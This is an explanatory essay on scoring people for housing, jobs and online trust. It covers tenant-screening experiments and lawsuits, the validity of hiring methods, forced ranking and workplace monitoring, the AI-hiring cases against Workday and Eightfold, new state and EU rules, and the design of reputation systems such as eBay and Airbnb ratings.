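For applicants in the middle category, the full details made almost no difference. For eviction records alone, landlords with full details accepted 74% of the applicants whose cases had not ended in eviction and 68% of those with an eviction order, a gap that could easily be due to chance. About half of the landlords who described their approach in writing said they had a blanket policy on eviction records, and one asked, "Who wants to deal with that headache?"

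Showing a risk score had a larger effect, which So interprets as automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's assessment even with better information at hand. This is probably right for the middle category. But So's scores sensibly reflected how serious each record was, and landlords who saw them distinguished eviction orders from filings better than landlords who read the details. A good score could therefore correct some of a landlord's mistakes, though landlords would probably trust a bad score just as much.

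The participants had no money at stake, and the researcher, So, couldn't verify that they were landlords. Most managed fewer than 10 units, so the results provide little evidence about large companies.

Field research better shows what landlords do when they have more discretion. Eva Rosen, Philip Garboden and Jennifer Cossyleon interviewed 157 landlords and property managers in Baltimore, Cleveland, Dallas and Washington, DC. *Discrimination without Discriminants*, an early version of their study, found that larger landlords relied on scores, while smaller ones often went by "gut feelings" and visits to applicants' homes. By the team's figures, which So cites, 44% of landlords with one to five units checked credit and 59% checked eviction records.

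According to the field study in NLIHC's *Racial Stereotypes Pervade Tenant Screening Processes* (2021), applicants often had to present themselves as exceptions to racial and ethnic stereotypes to pass as good tenants. This is much more clearly a judgment of character than a credit check is. The CFPB regrets that a single score has replaced the "nuanced and holistic evaluation" that smaller landlords used to make, but that description sounds too generous given these findings. Discretion did sometimes help applicants, because landlords could overlook a low credit score or an old eviction when someone had a housing voucher, a public subsidy that pays part of the rent.

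### Who is responsible for a refusal?

SafeRent, a screening company, sold a score that didn't allow this kind of discretion. Cohen Milstein, a law firm representing the applicants who sued, says that landlords couldn't adjust the score and that its formula ignored housing vouchers, even though public authorities paid on average over 73% of a voucher holder's rent. At that rate, a tenant with a voucher would pay about $540 a month for a $2,000 flat. Old card debts are a much weaker reason to refuse that tenant than one who has to pay the full rent.

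The applicants argued that the score discriminated against Black and Hispanic voucher holders in Massachusetts. SafeRent replied that it wasn't responsible, because landlords made the final decision. Fortune (2024) reports that the Justice Department supported the applicants on this point and that the judge let the discrimination claims continue.

The court approved a $2.275 million settlement in November 2024. For five years, SafeRent can't supply a score or a score-based recommendation for applicants with vouchers, and landlords who request a score must certify that the applicant doesn't have a voucher (Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024)). Any new score for voucher holders needs outside validation. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the original score was discriminatory.

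The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, has since ruled in favour of another screening company in *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026). Carmen Arroyo wanted to move to a larger flat in her building in Connecticut so that her son Mikhail, who had suffered a brain injury, could live with her. The management company, WinnResidential, screened him with CoreLogic's CrimSAFE product and refused him in April 2016.

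The on-site manager could see only that CrimSAFE had found a record. Carmen didn't learn until December that it was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania, which was later withdrawn. WinnResidential let Mikhail move in after 14 months. CrimSAFE's report had included a request that the landlord verify that the record applied to him, but WinnResidential said it didn't know the facts behind such findings because it had "trust" in CoreLogic.

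The court ruled in February 2026 that the Fair Housing Act, the main US law against housing discrimination, can apply to screening companies. But it found that CoreLogic hadn't caused this refusal. WinnResidential had chosen which offences counted, how far back to look and who could see the details, and had made the decision.

This reasoning gives less protection to a company that sets the criteria itself, as SafeRent allegedly did. It also matters for products built on AI models. A landlord who asks for a list of applicants whose income is below a stated limit has set the rule, but one who asks which applicants seem most trustworthy leaves the model to choose the criteria. Nobody may be able to say afterwards what those criteria were.

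### New disclosure laws

Two states passed laws in 2026 that require landlords to tell applicants more at the start, and Virginia's goes further. The Virginia General Assembly's *HB 379* (2026) requires landlords to disclose their selection criteria, including anything that leads to automatic refusal, before they ask for money or information. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. HOME of Virginia, a housing group, expects it to save families from paying fees for homes they could never get.

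Colorado's law, in force from 1 January 2027, requires application forms to include the data the landlord will try to get, the screening company the landlord uses, and a general description of the factors that count (Colorado General Assembly's *Tenant Data Information* (2026)). A landlord could meet the last requirement by writing "credit history", but someone with a credit score of 610 still wouldn't know whether to apply.

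Disclosing a criterion doesn't make it fair. A landlord in Virginia could announce that any eviction filing, even one that a court dismissed, means refusal. But a tenant whose case was dismissed could then avoid paying the application fee, and a fair housing group could challenge the rule without guessing what it was.

Enforcement may be getting weaker. Private fair housing groups and the Justice Department processed 20,805 discrimination complaints in 2025, down from 24,001 in 2024, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report*. The Alliance, which represents many of these groups, says that attempts to cut their federal funding forced some to close temporarily and most to reduce services. The number may therefore have fallen because fewer people were available to handle complaints, rather than because landlords behaved better.

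### Checking income and guessing at reliability

An assistant can check applicants against a published income rule without judging their character. Suppose a landlord charges $1,500 a month and requires tenants to earn at least three times the rent. An applicant on $60,000 a year earns $5,000 a month before tax, or 3.3 times the rent, and passes. An assistant can do this calculation for a hundred applicants. Each applicant can repeat the calculation, and anyone who fails because a payslip is missing can send it. The rule may still be too strict, particularly for people with housing vouchers.

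Income checks go wrong too. In CalMatters' *People — not computers — should be deciding if my family can rent a home* (2026), Dillon Forst describes applying for a flat in San Diego County with his wife before their baby was born. They received an approval email and signed lease documents, but the income check remained unresolved even after an employee acknowledged a calculation error. Forst had worked as a mortgage banker for eight years and could check the figures himself, but most applicants couldn't, so they need to see the calculation and know who can correct it.

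The same facts can also go into a much vaguer request. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) tested language models with a fictional applicant who earned $60,000, had a credit score of 680, had missed no rent in five years and had good references from two landlords. It asked only for a rating from 0 to 100. A landlord could check each of those facts against a rule, but a rating such as 78 would come with no reasons.

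Social media is a worse source than any of these records. The applicant's posts weren't about renting, and a landlord who reads them will probably learn about the applicant's religion, children or disability. The Fair Housing Act forbids landlords from discriminating on any of these grounds. If the landlord then refuses the applicant, it will be hard to show that this information played no part in the decision, and even the landlord may not be sure that it didn't.

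Judging applicants by their friends or relatives is unfair because people can't pay off someone else's debts or delete someone else's posts. How an applicant writes is also poor evidence. Spelling mistakes may come from dyslexia or from writing in a second language, and anyone can now get an assistant to polish an email. Even if some of these signals predicted missed rent, applicants couldn't usefully dispute them, which is the same drawback the device types had at the German online shop.

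References from previous landlords are a borderline case. Whether a tenant paid on time is a fact about the tenancy, and bank statements can settle a disagreement about it. But if a landlord asks whether she was a good tenant, the answer is an opinion, and a negative one might reflect unpaid rent or her justified complaint about the heating. A landlord can ask for that opinion but should find out what happened before holding it against her.

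Small landlords have a good case for getting help with screening. A large company can pay lawyers and compliance staff, while someone with one flat to let may have only a confusing report and a gut feeling. Subject to the developer's conditions for housing decisions, an assistant could explain that "civil new filing" doesn't mean eviction, point out that a report gives no outcome for a case, or turn vague preferences into written criteria. Each of these would address a mistake that landlords made in So's experiment or a gap in the reports he collected. If the assistant also offered an overall impression of the applicant, the landlord might well remember only that.

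## When is ranking workers and job applicants acceptable?

Employers have better evidence than landlords about which questions are worth asking. For about a century, psychologists have compared what employers learn about applicants with how well those applicants later do the job. This research is most useful for choosing new staff, and it gives much less support to some of the other ratings employers want.

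| Task | Typical evidence | Connection with the job |
|---|---|---|
| Screening applicants | CVs, interviews, tests, samples of work | Close for a sample of the work, loose for hobbies or gaps in a CV |
| Ranking staff on performance | Output, errors, complaints, managers' ratings | Close if staff do similar work in similar conditions |
| Predicting misconduct or resignation | Questionnaires, past breaches, pay, length of service | Mixed, because the event may never happen |
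| Rating loyalty or attitude | Messages, surveys, attendance at social events | Usually loose |

A hospital that needs a payroll clerk could have every applicant check the same ten payslips and rank them by how many mistakes they make. Checking payslips is part of the job, and applicants can see what they got wrong. The hospital could also rank its existing clerks by errors, as long as it doesn't compare clerks who handle fixed salaries with clerks who handle complicated overtime. Reading the clerks' messages to judge whether they believe in the hospital has little to do with payroll.

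### How well selection methods predict performance

Researchers judge a selection method by its validity, usually the correlation between applicants' results and a later measure of their performance, such as a supervisor's rating. A correlation of 0 means the results don't help predict the rating, and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

Like lenders, employers only see results for the people they accept. If a company hires only applicants with high test scores, its employees' scores will be close together, and the test will look less useful than it is. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation between test scores and job performance upwards. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that earlier reviews had adjusted it too far. Many of the underlying studies had tested existing employees, whom companies had mostly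 chosen by other means, so the correlation needed less adjustment.

Their estimates are lower than those in Schmidt and Hunter's standard review from 1998:

| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
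| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.19 |

In a structured interview, interviewers ask every applicant the same job-related questions and score the answers on a fixed scale. An unstructured interview is more like a conversation, and its estimated validity fell by half. Integrity tests are questionnaires on topics such as past dishonesty and attitudes to theft.

Researchers still disagree about how large the adjustment should be, and Oh, Le and Roth (2023) think Sackett and colleagues corrected too little. But structured interviews predict job performance better than unstructured ones in both sets of estimates.

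### What a correlation means for one applicant

Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in performance that the method accounts for. For structured interviews, this is 0.42², or about 18%.

It may be easier to think about two applicants picked at random. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the chance that the higher scorer turns out to be the better worker is:

chance = 1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

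Here r is the correlation, and the arcsine is in radians. The chance is 64% for a structured interview, 60% for an integrity test and 56% for an unstructured interview, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Those odds are still useful to an employer that hires many people. Suppose call-centre workers resolve an average of 50 calls a day, with a standard deviation of 10, and a company hires the top tenth of its applicants. People in the top tenth score about 1.75 standard deviations above the average. With structured interviews, the company can expect them to resolve about 7 more calls a day (1.75 × 0.42 × 10) than people hired at random. With unstructured interviews, the gain is about 3 calls a day.

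So the company has a good reason to use the ranking, but it has learned very little about the person who just missed the cut-off. Many of the people it rejects would have done the job better than some of the people it hires.

### Is structured scoring fairer than judgment?

Employers who use structured scoring argue that the realistic alternative is a manager's hunch, which is less accurate and harder to check. The evidence on accuracy is fairly strong. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) found that assessments of applicants correlated with job performance at 0.44 when a formula combined the information, and at 0.28 when experts combined the same information in their heads.

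Managers don't necessarily improve on a score by overruling it. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. New hires stayed about 15% longer once the test was in use. The managers who made the most exceptions to its recommendations hired people who left sooner.

An accurate selection method can still be unfair. Sackett and colleagues also found that white applicants scored an average of 0.79 standard deviations higher than Black applicants on cognitive ability tests, but only 0.23 higher in structured interviews. If an employer set a pass mark that 20% of white applicants reached, about 5% of Black applicants would pass the cognitive test and about 14% would pass the interview. Structured interviews also predict job performance better, so an employer would have trouble justifying relying on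 the cognitive test alone.

A formula can also reproduce the prejudices of the people it replaces. Amazon trained an experimental recruiting tool on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. It abandoned the tool after its engineers found that the tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

The employers' argument is therefore a good reason to ask everyone the same relevant questions and score the answers consistently, which a panel with a printed form can do. It is a much weaker reason to use software that scores CVs by a method nobody has compared with job performance. Language models can also introduce their own biases.

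### Ranking staff against each other

Under forced ranking, managers must place a fixed share of their staff in the top and bottom groups. General Electric made the practice famous under chief executive Jack Welch. It ranked 20% of staff at the top and 10% at the bottom, and those at the bottom often lost their jobs. Microsoft dropped its version in 2013.

The main problem with making every manager name exactly one poor performer is that the number varies from team to team. Suppose 10% of a company's employees do poor work and are spread at random over teams of ten. About 35% of teams will have no poor performers, but their managers must still name someone. Another 26% will have two or more, and their managers can name only one.

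Forced ranking stops a lenient manager from giving everybody top marks, and it can make people work harder. In *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution*, Berger, Harbring and Sliwka (2013) paid people to do a task in a laboratory and had supervisors rate them for a bonus. Productivity was 6% to 12% higher when the supervisors had to give different grades. But forced ranking did harm when workers could easily sabotage each other, which real colleagues can usually do by not helping.

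A ranking is also no more accurate than the ratings it is based on. Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000) analysed ratings of more than 4,000 managers by their bosses, colleagues and subordinates. The individual rater's habits accounted for more than half of the variation in the ratings, while the manager's performance accounted for about a quarter or less. If an assistant turns such ratings into a ranked list, they will look more precise but be no more accurate.

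Comparing staff is easier to defend when the manager sets a standard that everyone could meet. For example, if the standard is no more than two errors per hundred payslips, every clerk on an excellent team can pass.

### Monitoring at work

Employers may hope to replace managers' opinions with data from computers, cameras and phones. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes*, Ravid, White and colleagues (2023) combined 94 samples totalling more than 23,000 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, but found that it slightly increases stress. Workers viewed monitoring more favourably when it was open and less invasive.

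This is an average, and narrower monitoring can work. Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by staff. Theft fell and sales rose, mostly because existing workers changed their behaviour. The software looked for suspicious transactions at the till, which the restaurants had an obvious reason to check. Employers have no such obvious reason to count keystrokes in most office work, and an employee can raise the count by typing nonsense.

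### Predicting theft, resignation and disloyalty

Integrity tests are the closest thing in hiring to a tested measure of trustworthiness. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) estimated a correlation of 0.32 between test scores and misconduct at work. The correlation was 0.42 in studies where people reported their own misconduct, but only 0.15 in studies that used employers' records. Both kinds of study have a weakness, because people may lie about their misconduct and employers don't detect all of it.

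Even at the middle estimate, a correlation of 0.32, an employer would reject many honest people. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants would steal, and the employer rejects the 200 with the worst scores. Under bell-curve assumptions, it would reject about 21 future thieves and 179 honest people. Rejecting 200 people at random would screen out about 10 thieves. An employer filling jobs with access to cash might accept rejecting that many honest people to screen out more thieves, but it has no grounds for telling any of the 200 that they are dishonest.

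Predictions about who will resign can sound more accurate than they are. IBM's chief executive said in 2019 that its software could predict with 95% accuracy which employees were about to leave. If 5% of employees leave in a given period, someone who predicts that everybody will stay is also right 95% of the time. To assess the claim, an employer would need to know how many leavers the software identified and how many employees who stayed were wrongly flagged.

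Whether a ranking is acceptable depends heavily on what the employer does with it. If a worker is rated likely to resign, the company might ask about their workload or raise their pay. It might instead quietly pass them over for promotion, which would punish them for something they haven't done and could lead them to resign.

Loyalty is even harder to rate, because there is no agreed outcome to check the rating against. The manager who wants a ranking from chat messages would probably count complaints as disloyalty. But the economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that loyal members of an organisation are often the ones who complain, because they want it to improve, while others just leave. American law also gives most private-sector employees the right to discuss pay and conditions with each other, so giving them low scores for "negative" messages could amount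 to punishing them for exercising that right.

### Mobley v. Workday

The biggest American case about scoring applicants is against Workday. More than 11,500 organisations use its software. Derek Mobley sued the company in February 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024 the court let him argue that Workday could be liable as an "agent" of the employers using its tools, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026).

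Much of the case is about disparate impact, the same idea as the effects test in lending. *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* explains that an employer can defend a practice that has a disparate impact by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Evidence of validity is therefore central to the defence. The applicant can still win by pointing to an alternative, perhaps a structured interview, that would meet the employer's needs with less harm and that the employer refused to use.

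Judge Rita Lin ruled in March 2026 that job applicants can bring such claims under the federal age discrimination law. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately.

Her ruling of 22 June 2026 went mostly against Workday. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, go through it claim by claim:

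- Claims under California's employment discrimination law can continue, even for applicants and jobs elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its Californian headquarters.
- Workday's liability under that law doesn't depend on whether its customers are liable. It can be directly responsible for what it does on an employer's behalf.
- One applicant can argue that the tools treat signs of medical leave as a stand-in for disability.
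- The judge dismissed another applicant's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, and rejected a theory that Workday was liable as an employer in its own right. The plaintiffs hadn't had permission to add either.

The judge was deciding whether the allegations could go forward and did not find that the tools discriminate. Workday disputes that the tools scored most of the people involved. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November, Workday asked the court to break up that group and refuse permission for wider class claims, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says that employers turn the features on, configure them and decide whom to reject.

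Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway. It would be more useful to compare how often older and younger applicants with similar qualifications advanced, with and without the feature. Workday says the data the two sides have exchanged doesn't include age. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

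### Eightfold's match score

Kistler and Bhaumik's lawsuit against Eightfold argues that the scores it gives job applicants are consumer reports. Kistler, who has about 19 years of experience in product and project management, applied for jobs at companies including PayPal and Microsoft and didn't get an interview through Eightfold. Because the lawsuit doesn't rely on a discrimination claim, she doesn't have to prove that a score was biased or even wrong.

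Kistler and Bhaumik describe the calculation using an Eightfold engineer's own account:

1. A language model compares the text of the job description with the applicant's profile, so that it can recognise similar work under different job titles.
2. The software works out more specific features, such as shared skills, the applicant's likely next job title and how similar their past employers are to this one. It also compares the applicant with people who have done well in the job.
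3. A model combines these features into a score from 0 to 5, in steps of 0.5. Eightfold trained it on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs.

Shared skills are relevant to most jobs. Similar past employers are a weaker sign, and using them could disadvantage someone from a small or unfamiliar company. The training data is a bigger issue, because the recorded outcomes include who got interviews, offers or jobs. Those are employers' choices, so a model could predict them accurately and still be poor at predicting who will do good work.

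The complaint also quotes a privacy policy that allows Eightfold to infer applicants' "attitudes" and "predispositions". Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) mentions labels such as "team player" and "introvert", which an applicant would struggle to disprove.

In *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*, the lawyer Jon Polenberg (2026) defends Eightfold's position. He argues that the software only responds when somebody uses it, and that the responsibility belongs to whoever controls the data, the timing and the use of the results. He thinks legislators should write new rules if the old ones don't fit. But the plaintiffs claim that Eightfold keeps applicants' data and can use it to evaluate other people for other employers, which would give it much of that control.

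On 4 August 2026, a federal judge heard arguments on Eightfold's request to dismiss the case. The sums at stake are large, because the federal law allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per violation and California's law allows at least $10,000.

### Illinois, Colorado and California

State laws mostly require employers to tell people about automated decisions and let a human check some of them. Since January 2026, Illinois employers have had to notify workers and applicants when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, discipline and dismissal. They also can't use postcodes as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic. The state proposed detailed rules on what the notice should contain but withdrew them in June, so employers have little official guidance.

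Colorado's original AI law would have required employers to assess the risks of their systems and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The state replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law, which applies from 1 January 2027, focuses on notice and disclosure. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, it does not require employers to have a risk management programme or carry out an annual assessment. Applicants may therefore be told that a system scored them even though no one has checked whether it works.

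California's No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, bars employers from relying solely on AI to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it primarily, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision with other information, such as personnel files or peer reviews. The worker must get written notice, a description of the data and the name of someone who can explain the decision, according to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026). Newsom had earlier vetoed a broader version that also covered hiring and promotion. HR Dive reported that he had complained of "unfocused notification requirements" for even harmless tools.

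Requiring other evidence is better than asking a human to approve a score, but it will help less if that evidence is a rating from a manager who had already seen the score. These rules cover dismissal and discipline, so they don't apply to a ranking that only affects promotion, but separate California privacy regulations will cover hiring, pay and other significant employment decisions from January 2027.

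### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive has the strictest rules on automated suspension. It covers people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers, and its main rules on algorithms protect the self-employed as well as employees. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, so it is too early to say how well it works.

In Italy, Deliveroo gave riders a reliability score that affected how early they could book shifts. Riders lost points if they missed a shift without cancelling at least 24 hours ahead, whatever the reason, including illness or a strike. In December 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that the system was discriminatory.

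Under the directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Software can still flag an account for suspected fraud. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that isn't possible, pay compensation.

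An employee could easily approve hundreds of suspensions without reading them. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in Uber's dismissal of several drivers for alleged fraud was little more than symbolic. The directive tries to prevent this by requiring reviewers to have the training and authority to overrule the software, and by protecting them from punishment when they do. Platforms will have to pay for enough reviewers to deal quickly with a driver who may be dangerous, but that seems reasonable when workers could otherwise lose their income overnight because of a mistaken match.

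The directive also bars platforms from using automated systems to process workers' private conversations or emotional states, predict whether they will join a union, or collect data about them when they aren't working or offering to work.

### Life outside work

Employers elsewhere often look at applicants' private lives, usually through social media. In *Social Media for Selection?* (2016), Van Iddekinge, Lanivich and colleagues asked recruiters to rate the Facebook profiles of students applying for jobs, then followed the students into work. The ratings did not usefully predict supervisors' later assessments or who left. They also tended to favour women and white applicants. Students' profiles may differ from those of older workers, but the result gives employers no reason to think that a general search through someone's posts will improve their choice. Credit checks are similarly weak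 evidence of honesty at work.

Some American states protect what people do in their own time. Colorado generally forbids employers from dismissing someone for lawful activities outside working hours, unless the conduct relates to a genuine requirement of the job or creates a conflict of interest. This is sensible, because what someone does outside work only sometimes matters to their job. A delivery driver who loses their licence at the weekend can't drive the van on Monday, and an accountant who steals from a local sports club gives an employer a specific reason to worry about its money.

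A person's friends, politics, drinking and relationships are much harder to connect with a duty of the job. "Judgment" and "culture fit" are such broad terms that an employer can use them to justify considering almost anything. A nurse who posts a patient's photograph from home has broken a duty to that patient, but if the same nurse posts holiday photographs with a drink in hand, the hospital learns nothing about how the nurse treats patients.

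## How do reputation systems differ from social scoring?

A reputation system collects and displays ratings from people who have dealt with one another. On eBay, for example, a buyer rates one purchase, and other users see the rating. In Meritown, officials awarded the points, and the total covered everything from volunteering to bankruptcy. The difference shrinks when a company adds other data to its users' ratings, or when people rate someone they have never done business with.

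### Why strangers need ratings

On eBay, the buyer normally pays before the seller posts the goods, so the buyer risks that the item is worse than described and that the seller gets careless once paid. *Reputation Feedback and Trust in Online Platforms* gives a similar example of carelessness, an Airbnb host who skimps on cleaning between guests.

If buyers can't tell good sellers from bad ones, they offer everybody a low price to cover the risk. Honest sellers then earn too little and leave. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) explains how ratings can prevent this. Buyers can see how earlier sales went, and a seller who cheats one buyer risks losing many later ones. Ratings may also discourage dishonest people from joining.

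A seller with a terrible record can open a new account. Newcomers therefore have to start at some disadvantage, or sellers would have little reason to maintain a good record on an old account. This is hard on honest newcomers, but they can improve their position by trading honestly.

### From ratings to an estimate

A simple percentage is misleading when there are only a few ratings, because a seller with one happy customer has a perfect record. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a method that takes the amount of evidence into account. In its simplest form, it estimates the chance that the next transaction will go well as:

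estimate = (good ratings + 1) ÷ (all ratings + 2)

The calculation starts by treating every possible rate of good service, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely. Each rating then makes some rates more likely and others less likely. The estimate is the average of all the rates, weighted by how likely each one is.

| Good ratings | Simple percentage | Estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.50 | 0.29 |
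| 1 of 1 | 100% | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 0.89 | 0.03 |

The standard deviation shows roughly how far the true rate could easily be from the estimate. For the seller with one rating, it is so large that the estimate of 0.67 means very little.

Starting a newcomer at 0.50 is also a choice, and a harsh one in a market where most people are honest. One bad rating would lower the estimate to 0.33. If the site added 9 and 10 in the formula instead of 1 and 2, a newcomer would start at 0.90, and one bad rating would only lower the estimate to 0.82.

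Jøsang and Ismail also give older ratings less weight. Suppose a seller gets ten good ratings followed by five bad ones. If all the ratings count equally, the estimate is 0.65. If each rating loses a fifth of its weight whenever a new one arrives, the estimate is 0.36, which is a better warning that something has gone wrong. This also helps sellers who improve after a bad start, because their early ratings count for less over time.

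### What averages hide

Two sellers can each have 90 good ratings out of 100, even if one posted ten parcels late and the other took payment for ten expensive cameras and never sent them. A buyer would need to read the comments to learn the difference.

Average ratings can also hide a plan to cheat. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned through honest sales and by rating each other favourably. The buyer became suspicious just in time. Giving more weight to expensive transactions would have made this harder, because small sales would have raised the men's ratings less.

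Readers lose further information when they look at star ratings. *Aggregation processes in customer rating systems* describes research finding that people tend to treat four and five stars alike as "positive". But Uber drivers with an average of 4.6 have been at risk of losing access to the app. A passenger who gives four stars to be nice may therefore harm the driver without knowing it.

### What a good history is worth

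Resnick and colleagues tested whether buyers pay for a good reputation by working with John Swanson, an established eBay dealer in vintage postcards. More than 2,000 buyers had rated him positively and one negatively. The researchers paired similar lots and randomly chose one from each pair for Swanson to sell under his usual name. He sold the other under one of seven new identities, with the same service. Because Swanson made every sale, the experiment avoided a common problem in this research, which is that sellers with better ratings may also have better goods.

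In the 198 pairs analysed, Swanson's usual identity sold 63% of its lots and the new ones sold 56%. Buyers were willing to pay the usual identity an estimated 8.1% more, or about $1.23 on a typical lot.

This estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range from just below zero to about 19%. Some of Swanson's old customers also bid in the experiment, so part of the premium may come from their experience with him rather than from his public score. Still, most observational studies also find a premium, and a modest one is a proportionate reward for thousands of honest sales. A newcomer earns slightly less on a box of postcards, which is a much smaller penalty than being unable to buy a plane ticket.

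In a second experiment, researchers planted one or two negative ratings on some new sellers and compared them with new sellers who had none. The negative ratings made no measurable difference over 35 pairs of lots. Buyers probably didn't click past the overall score, which eBay calculated by subtracting negative ratings from positive ones.

A seller's past ratings can help predict how buyers will rate later sales. In eBay data on sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, 0.71% of sales by those with clean records led to a neutral or negative rating, compared with 2.5% for sellers who already had one such rating. But even the second group satisfied nearly all the buyers who rated them, so one complaint was a poor reason to call any of these sellers dishonest.

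### Retaliation and inflation

Ratings are only informative if people will give bad ones. On eBay in the mid-2000s, buyers and sellers rated each other, and whoever rated second could see the first rating. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) found strong signs of retaliation in about 700,000 transactions. When both sides left a bad rating, the seller's came second more than 85% of the time. Sellers who gave a negative rating typically did so within a day of receiving one.

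Many buyers seem to have kept quiet to avoid this. Of the users with ratings, 67% had a perfect record, but another research team estimated that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of transactions.

One remedy is to hide both ratings until both people have submitted theirs or the deadline has passed. After RentACoder, a site for hiring programmers, introduced this in 2005, the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21. But average ratings barely changed, and programmers received fewer ratings. eBay instead let buyers add detailed ratings of sellers, but didn't let sellers rate buyers the same way.

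Many raters don't want to hurt anyone, so preventing retaliation doesn't solve the whole problem. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) studied a large online labour market that already hid ratings until both sides had submitted them. The share of workers receiving five stars rose from 33% to 85% in six years. To see whether the work had improved, the researchers compared the stars with the written comments, which had also become warmer, but by much less. They estimated that lower standards explained more than half of the rise in ratings.

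For ten months, the site also asked employers for a private rating that workers and other employers wouldn't see. Of the employers who privately said they would definitely not hire a worker again, 28.4% had publicly given that worker four stars or more. When the site began publishing the private ratings in anonymous batches, they started to rise as well.

Filippas and colleagues think rating inflation reinforces itself because each bad rating does more damage as bad ratings become rarer, which makes people even more reluctant to give them. This is a difficult problem for any trustworthiness score that relies on other people's opinions. Raters are most honest when nothing depends on the score, but then the score isn't much use.

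Someone reading a rating needs to know what is normal on that site, because even a score of 4.7 out of 5 may be below average.

### Discrimination on Airbnb and in gig work

Many sites add names and photographs to ratings because people feel safer when they can see whom they are dealing with. Edelman and Luca (2014), in *Digital Discrimination*, looked at what this might cost Black hosts on Airbnb. They collected New York City's listings on one day in 2012 and had workers classify the hosts' photographs by race. Non-Black hosts charged about 12% more than Black hosts for similar flats with similar ratings. The comparison can't rule out unmeasured differences, but the researchers controlled for the main features a guest would see on the site.

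An experiment on Airbnb gives stronger evidence. Edelman, Luca and Svirsky (2017), in *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy*, sent about 6,400 enquiries to hosts in five American cities from accounts that were identical except for the name. Hosts accepted about 50% of guests with distinctively white names and 42% of those with distinctively African-American names. Hosts may also have inferred social class from the names. Those with a recent review from an African-American guest showed no gap, so a subset of hosts was probably responsible for most of it.

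In both studies, the problem came from the profile shown with the ratings. A site can reduce the problem by showing less of the profile, as eBay did by hiding names and photographs until after a purchase. More reviews could help too. If guests use a host's race to guess at the quality of a flat, they have less reason to do so once 50 people have reviewed it. But reviews won't help with guests who don't want to stay with a Black host, whatever the flat is like.

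Ratings can also be biased. Sora Jun, Tristan Botelho and colleagues studied customers' ratings of workers on a home services platform. JBHE's *How Different Rating Systems Affect the Racial Earning Gap in Gig Work* reports that non-white workers averaged 4.72 stars and white workers 4.79. This small difference led non-white workers to earn 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned. When the platform replaced the stars with a thumbs up or down, the racial gap in ratings disappeared for new workers, according to Rice Business.

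*A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* argues that a five-star scale leaves room for subtle bias. A customer with a slight prejudice can give four stars instead of five, but is unlikely to give satisfactory work a thumbs down. With only a thumbs up or down, customers can no longer separate good work from excellent work, but the platform probably didn't lose much because most of them were already giving five stars.

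### Where European law draws the line

In paragraph 174 of its guidelines on banned AI practices, the European Commission distinguishes social scoring from users' ratings of a service, such as ratings of drivers on a car-sharing platform or hosts on an accommodation platform. It describes such a rating as a "mere aggregation of individual human scores", which doesn't necessarily involve AI. The distinction no longer applies if somebody combines the ratings with other information and uses AI to evaluate individuals in a way that meets all the other conditions of the ban.

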